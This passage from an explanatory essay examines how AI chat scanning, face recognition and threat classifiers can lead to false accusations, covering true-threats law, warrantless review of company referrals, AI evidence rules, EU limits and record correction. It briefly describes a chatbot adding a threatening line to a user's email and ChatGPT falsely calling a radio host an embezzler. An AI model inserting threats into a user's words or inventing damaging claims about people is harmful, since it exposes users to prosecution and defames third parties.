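The best-documented wrongful arrests come from face recognition. Techdirt reports that police arrested a Tennessee grandmother at gunpoint while she was looking after four grandchildren. Software had linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and she spent five months in jail before her release on December 24, 2025. Maryland police wrongly identified another woman, who spent six months in jail. According to the ACLU of Georgia, she was the fourteenth person in the US known to have been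 wrongfully arrested because of such an error.

Fourteen is a minimum because it includes only cases that came to light, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many searches the police ran. Each case began with a lead that investigators could have checked against where the person was at the time. The ACLU says the Maryland police hid their use of face recognition from the court when they applied for an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a Florida crab fisherman makes a similar claim in a lawsuit filed in June 2026, saying that police used a false match to get the warrant and concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. The ACLU campaigns against this use of the technology, and the Florida police may dispute his account.

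The same omission would be easy with text. An officer could quote the playwright's four sentences in a warrant application without mentioning that a scanner had found them in a notes app. The judge would then have no reason to ask what else was in the notes.

### Who bears the errors?

By September 2023 at least five Black plaintiffs had sued US police over arrests that followed false face matches, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). The lawsuits show that Black people have been jailed after false matches, but without a record of whose faces police search for, they can't show how much more often the software fails for Black people.

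Errors in reading text could affect some groups more than others for other reasons. In a 2023 Supreme Court case on threats, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that "the burdens of overcriminalization will fall hardest on certain groups." She argued that outsiders are more likely to misread the language of religious and cultural minorities, and cited research on how people perceive rap lyrics. AI-text detectors are also biased against some writers.

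No one has published figures on who is harmed when machine-written text triggers an alert. Chatbots write standard English, so a scanner that misreads dialect might make fewer mistakes with chatbot text. But people who struggle with English or with writing have the most reason to let a chatbot draft their messages, so their accounts may contain more of it and trigger more of these alerts.

### When are machine-written words a threat?

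The First Amendment protects much violent speech but not "true threats". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, describes a prosecution over online posts that called for shooting immigration agents. The judge let the case proceed, relying on the Supreme Court's definition of a true threat, under which the speaker "means to communicate a serious expression of an intent" to commit unlawful violence.

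In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023, text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view the words as threatening violence. The defendant had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. The Colorado jury had to decide only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, which the Supreme Court held was not enough. The justices wanted to avoid a chilling effect, in which people who fear that a court will misjudge them hold back lawful speech too.

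No well-known ruling applies this test to words a machine wrote, but its logic helps the tenant whose chatbot added that his landlord would regret ignoring him. If he skimmed the email and never noticed the line, he may have been careless, but he can't have consciously disregarded how it would sound, as the test requires. If he noticed it and sent it anyway, he might have been reckless. The case would depend on what he read before sending the email, and his earlier draft would be good evidence of what he had meant to say. Someone whose AI agent sent a threat without showing it to them would have an even stronger defense.

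The playwright never sent his monologue to anyone. A Michigan court recently held, according to a State Bar of Michigan summary, that a threat is complete when the speaker intentionally communicates it to a listener, who need not be the target. An app that copies notes to a server is hardly a listener. Typing a threat to a chatbot is less clear, because Florida's law covers threats that another person may view. Publicity about scanning could make things worse for users in Florida, because once people know that staff read flagged chats, a prosecutor can argue that the user knew someone might see the words and take them seriously.

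A defendant who made threats while playing a fictional character may still have to stand trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Were Statements in Roblox Chats* (2025) reports on a man who made violent statements about Christians in a virtual church on Roblox, a gaming platform where some players act out roles. Two players took him seriously and called the FBI. Judge Alan Albright dismissed the charges because the man had spoken as a character in a game. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *United States v. Burger* (2026), holding that only a trial could establish whether the government had enough evidence.

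Albright had also refused to consider the man's searches for nearby festivals and types of ammunition, because nobody in the game had known about them. Such a rule could hurt an innocent person. If a judge could consider only what the recipient knew, the chat in which the playwright asked for a villain's speech couldn't be used to decide whether the monologue was a threat, because the person who read the monologue had never seen the chat. The chat would still be evidence of the playwright's state of mind.

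Other courts give context more weight. Patterson Belknap, a law firm, describes a federal appeal over abusive messages that a lawyer had sent to former partners. The court considered the setting of the messages instead of looking for particular "magic" words, and it upheld two convictions and reversed a third. A scanner that scores isolated sentences mostly ignores that setting.

The main gap in these protections is timing. Questions about what someone meant usually go to a jury, as the Michigan and Roblox rulings both held, so an innocent person may be cleared only after an arrest and months of waiting for trial. Police need only probable cause to arrest someone, and nobody has to prove anything about a person's state of mind to flag a text, refer it or put it in a police suspicious activity report.

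### Searches that begin with a company's report

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies, so AI companies can scan chats under their own terms. When a company reports something, police may generally review without a warrant only what the company's staff have already looked at.

The leading rulings concern abuse images, so they apply to chats only by analogy. In 2016 the Tenth Circuit ruled that NCMEC counts as part of the government under the Fourth Amendment, and that its staff had conducted a search by opening four email attachments when AOL's software had matched only one. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. The Second Circuit agreed in 2024 but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have ruled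 that police don't need a warrant, reasoning that a hash match already reveals what the file is.

That last argument doesn't work for prose, since a threat classifier only estimates what a text means. But OpenAI and Anthropic say that people read flagged conversations before a referral, so police can probably read the same messages without a warrant in any of these circuits. The human review that protects the playwright from a crude classifier therefore also lets police read his chat. Police would still normally need a warrant for the rest of his account, unless the company volunteered it under the federal exception for life-threatening emergencies.

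### Machine-made evidence in court

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a document needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the party says it is. Testimony from the person who received a text message may be enough for a screenshot of it. A judge can admit a forged message on that basis and leave the jury to decide whether to believe it.

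The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted a stricter rule for suspected AI fakes, but in 2025 it kept the draft in reserve. Under that rule, if the accused produced evidence that an item was fabricated, the other side would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee did put forward another proposal, Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025. Rule 707 would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. It would cover a scanner's threat score or an AI-text detector's verdict but not a forged message presented as human-written, so the draft in reserve would do more for someone who had been framed.

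Prosecutors can use a defendant's own statements as evidence, and also statements by others that the defendant adopted, which might include a chatbot's reply. When the chatbot produced the monologue, the playwright answered, "Perfect. I'll do it on the 14th." A prosecutor could argue that he had adopted every word. His lawyer would need the start of the conversation to show that he was talking about a monologue for a play.

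### European limits on automated decisions

EU data protection law gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Even where exceptions apply, people can usually ask for a human to intervene. A parallel EU directive sets similar limits for police.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a case can fall outside the rule if one employee reviews it before it goes to the police. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about a German credit-scoring agency that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who approves almost every flag might not count as a real check, though the ruling was about loans, not threats.

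The police directive may be more useful to someone like the playwright. It requires police to keep facts separate from personal assessments as far as possible. If they correct or erase data they have shared, they must notify the recipients, who must update their copies. The similar US duty to pass on corrections doesn't cover police SARs.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It also requires them to give users reasons when they suspend an account, but the right to an internal appeal covers only services that spread content to the public. A private notes app would have to tell the playwright why it closed his account, but would not have to offer him an appeal.

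### Correcting the record

What an accused person in the US can do depends mostly on whether they ever find out.

| Record or action | Does the person find out? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bank SAR | No, the bank may not say | None aimed at the report itself |
| Police SAR | Sometimes, if an officer visits | Asking the agency to review it |
| Account ban | Yes | Appeal to the company |
| AI company's referral | Often only when police arrive | No published appeal |
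| Wrongful arrest | Yes | Lawsuit for damages, and sealing the record where state law allows |

Bank SARs stay secret even in court. If a customer sues and demands the report, the bank has to refuse and may not even confirm that the report exists. The customer can still get the ordinary transaction records, but can't learn from them what was written in the report's narrative.

The five Californians did find out about the reports on them, but this helped them little. In *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2019), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the standard for police SARs had real effects and that people could challenge it in court. But it ruled that the government had not needed to consult the public on the standard, because it leaves so much to analysts' discretion. Analysts could also make many mistakes in using that discretion. The men challenged the standard, not the accuracy of particular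 reports, so even if they had won, the entries about them might have stayed in place.

A false accusation is harder to correct once it has been copied. When analysts decide that a report meets the standard and may be linked to terrorism, every law enforcement agency in the program can see it, as can the FBI and the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Ninth Circuit Upholds the Standard for Use of Terrorist-Related Information* (University of Cincinnati Law Review, 2019). The federal Privacy Act gives people a right to see and correct records about themselves but lets agencies exempt law enforcement files. If agencies shared a link to a single record, one correction would reach everyone, but it would not change text already pasted into a bulletin or summarized by AI.

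Compensation is easier to get than a cleared record, at least after an arrest. A Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to a man it had wrongly jailed for nearly a week, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. He could point to an arrest and a warrant, and he had an agency to sue. Someone who lost only an account, or whose name is in a database, would struggle to prove the harm.

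Suing the AI company over a false claim has not worked well either. A radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly described him as an embezzler, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company. Columbia Undergraduate Law Review's *The Listener's First Amendment* lists three grounds for the ruling: the statement had no defamatory meaning, the host could not show the necessary fault, and he could recover no damages. As a public figure, he faced a higher bar than a private person would. Someone who lost a job because an officer copied such a claim into a file would also have much stronger proof of damage.

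### The cost of missed attacks

Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge after OpenAI banned the killer's account without calling the police. Those deaths are far worse than any wrongful police visit or lost account. Threats also do harm when no attack follows. The singer in the Counterman case stopped walking alone and canceled performances. Anyone who proposes protections for the accused has to address the objection that they will leave more people like her in danger.

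The fear of that trade-off is sometimes exaggerated. Many scholars expected the Counterman ruling to make stalkers harder to convict and to lead courts to strike down stalking laws. In *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech*, Birnholtz and Kugler (2026) found that no court had struck down a state stalking or harassment statute because of the ruling, and that most courts don't apply it to protective orders. They warn that this depends on state courts continuing to read the ruling narrowly. Because they studied what courts did, their findings can't show whether stalkers behaved differently.

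Medicine handles a similar trade-off openly. As Techdirt's article points out, doctors often accept extra false alarms from tests for infectious diseases because a missed case can infect others, and they then examine the people who test positive. Patients with a false alarm normally learn the result, and their records show that the second test was negative. Threat detection mostly lacks these last two steps, which could be added without catching fewer dangerous people.

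Notifying people would be safest after their case closes. US wiretap law, which covers one of the most intrusive kinds of search, normally requires a judge to have the target notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though the judge can postpone the notice for good cause. A company or police force could similarly tell the playwright once it had cleared him. This would be harder for banks, because their reports may be used in investigations that last for years without the bank knowing.

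Deleting closed files involves a trade-off. In the earlier illustration, reviewers referred 72 dangerous people and 2,500 harmless ones out of 100 million accounts. Suppose the police cleared all the harmless people and, by mistake, 12 of the dangerous ones. Deleting every closed file would protect the 2,500 harmless people, but the police would lose a lead on the other 12. Only about one in 209 people with a closed file would be dangerous, but that is much higher than the rate of one in a million among all account holders, so the police would learn something from an old file if the same name came up again.

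The police could do better by recording why they cleared someone. Suppose that in 2,000 of the harmless cases they found a positive explanation, such as a chat that began with a request for a villain's speech, and in the rest they found nothing. Deleting the explained cases would leave 512 files, 12 of them about dangerous people, or one in 43. This would help the innocent people whose files were deleted and make the remaining files more useful. Some dangerous people would disguise their plans as fiction and have their files deleted too, so the police should delete a file only when the explanation predates the suspicion and nothing outside the chat points to a real plan.

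Publishing error rates would barely weaken detection, because a yearly percentage doesn't help anyone evade a scanner. But a company that wanted a low error rate could refer only the most blatant threats to the police, and it would have left out vaguer cases like the account at Tumbler Ridge. To prevent that, it would also have to publish how many of the people it banned but didn't report later attacked someone. It can't calculate either figure unless the police tell it how each case ended.
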